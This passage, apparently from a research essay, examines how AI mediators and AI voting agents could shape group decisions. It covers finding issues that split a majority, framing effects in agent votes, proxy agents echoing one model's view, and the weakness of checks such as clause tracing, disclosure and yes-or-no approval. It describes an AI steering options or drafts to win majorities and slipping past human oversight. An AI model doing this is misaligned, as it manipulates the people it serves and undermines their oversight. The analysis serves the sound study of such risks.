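A capable AI system might look for an issue that would split a majority. The closest evidence is Jones and colleagues' computer search for packages that defeat the majority, which used complete data on everyone's opinions. Campaigns usually lack such data, but an AI system might supply it by inferring opinions from people's messages and posts. This is an inference from separate findings, and the system would still need someone who could get the issue onto the agenda.

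Testing different wordings on a large scale is easier to imagine, since campaigns already test advertisements. It may be easier still when the voters are AI agents. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a fishery, wrote laws as computer code and voted on them. In a controlled test, Rehm varied one law that removed a member from the group.

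| What the agents voted on | Approval |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal, with the victim named | 8% |
| Removal deferred to a later round | 55% |
| Deferred removal, with a line naming the future victim | 33% |

The first two rows compare different laws, because one removal happens at once and the other happens later, so they don't show a pure framing effect. The last two rows are a better test because the law was the same in both. Adding a true statement about its consequences cut approval by 22 points. Most agents that voted on the deferred law without that statement mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not missed it. Rehm chose the variations, so the experiment shows how AI voters respond to the form of a question but doesn't show that an AI system would look for the most effective form.

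An AI system could also represent many people at once. On Low and colleagues' website, agents interview users, keep notes on their views and then join discussions in the users' absence. Opinions that agents wrote from these notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and those users may have differed from the rest, but the result suggests that the agents partly expressed the model's usual view instead of the user's. A vote among such agents can look like broad agreement when it is one model's opinion repeated many times. A company that supplied everyone's agents could influence both the options and the votes, whereas Pliny could influence only how the Senate counted its votes.

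In none of these studies of human groups did researchers find an AI system changing the options to reach a goal of its own. The charity facilitators had instructions to help groups agree, X wrote Grok's guidelines, and Wise and colleagues told their chatbots which side to take. Other researchers are building more direct tests among AI agents:

- *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives one member of a five-agent committee a secret tie to the weakest of four proposed speakers, then compares its ratings with those of neutral members.
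- *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) compares an AI voter's ballot with the one that would have served it best.
- *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) lets an AI agenda setter make the only final offer to three AI representatives, sometimes from a list where just one compromise benefits everyone.

Even in these tests, the researchers assign the interests. A positive result would show that a system can and will use its position strategically when given a reason, but not that it would develop such a reason by itself.

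### Can people check the mediator?

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for wider use of these systems with human oversight, and for evaluating the quality of the discussion rather than users' satisfaction. Zaghouani proposes a detailed scheme that has not yet been tested. Software would link each clause of a summary to the contributions behind it, and would check a link by removing a contribution and testing whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people would have to approve the final text.

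Tracing would catch invented opinions, but it would miss the steering that Parisi and colleagues suspect. The unusual proposals that the facilitators repeated came from participants, so every link would have been correct. Omissions are also harder to trace than inclusions. Zaghouani's scheme would penalise a summary for leaving out important criticisms, but someone first has to mark them as important.

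Using several mediators helps only if they make different mistakes. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across companies' models, and on Low and colleagues' website, agents that users ran elsewhere were as similar to one another as the agents the site ran itself. A better check is to assign mediators to groups at random and leave some groups without one, as Parisi and colleagues did. An organiser could then see whether outcomes depended on the mediator, but only with many groups working on the same question.

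Disclosure works fairly well against open persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing them its exact instructions reduced its effect on all 60 issues tested. A simple label did little. A facilitator with no instruction to persuade would have no such instruction to disclose. Publishing instructions can still help outsiders find the source of a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's to one line in the instructions X had published.

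Human approval is a weak check on an AI system if people can only say yes or no. In the council example, A and C would each like to spend 6 million on flood defences, which currently get nothing. If an AI system drafts a single proposal that leaves the road budget unchanged, both will prefer it to the existing policy as long as flood spending is above zero and below 12 million. The system can therefore choose almost any figure in that range and win a majority. Participants need to be able to amend the draft or compare it with others. They also have to use that power, but on Low and colleagues' website only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion that their agent submitted.

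AI could also help groups notice manipulation. A system that predicts everyone's rankings can repeat the vote with a different order, voting rule or set of drafts and report whether the winner changes. Before the residents voted on the data centre, it could ask them what options were missing, or it could show a council how each part of a package would do alone. Such warnings would be most useful against tricks that use the voting order or counting method, which a group can undo by changing the procedure. They would do less against a new issue that people care about. For example, A and C would still have wanted flood defences if software had warned the council that somebody was bringing them up to upset the existing budget.
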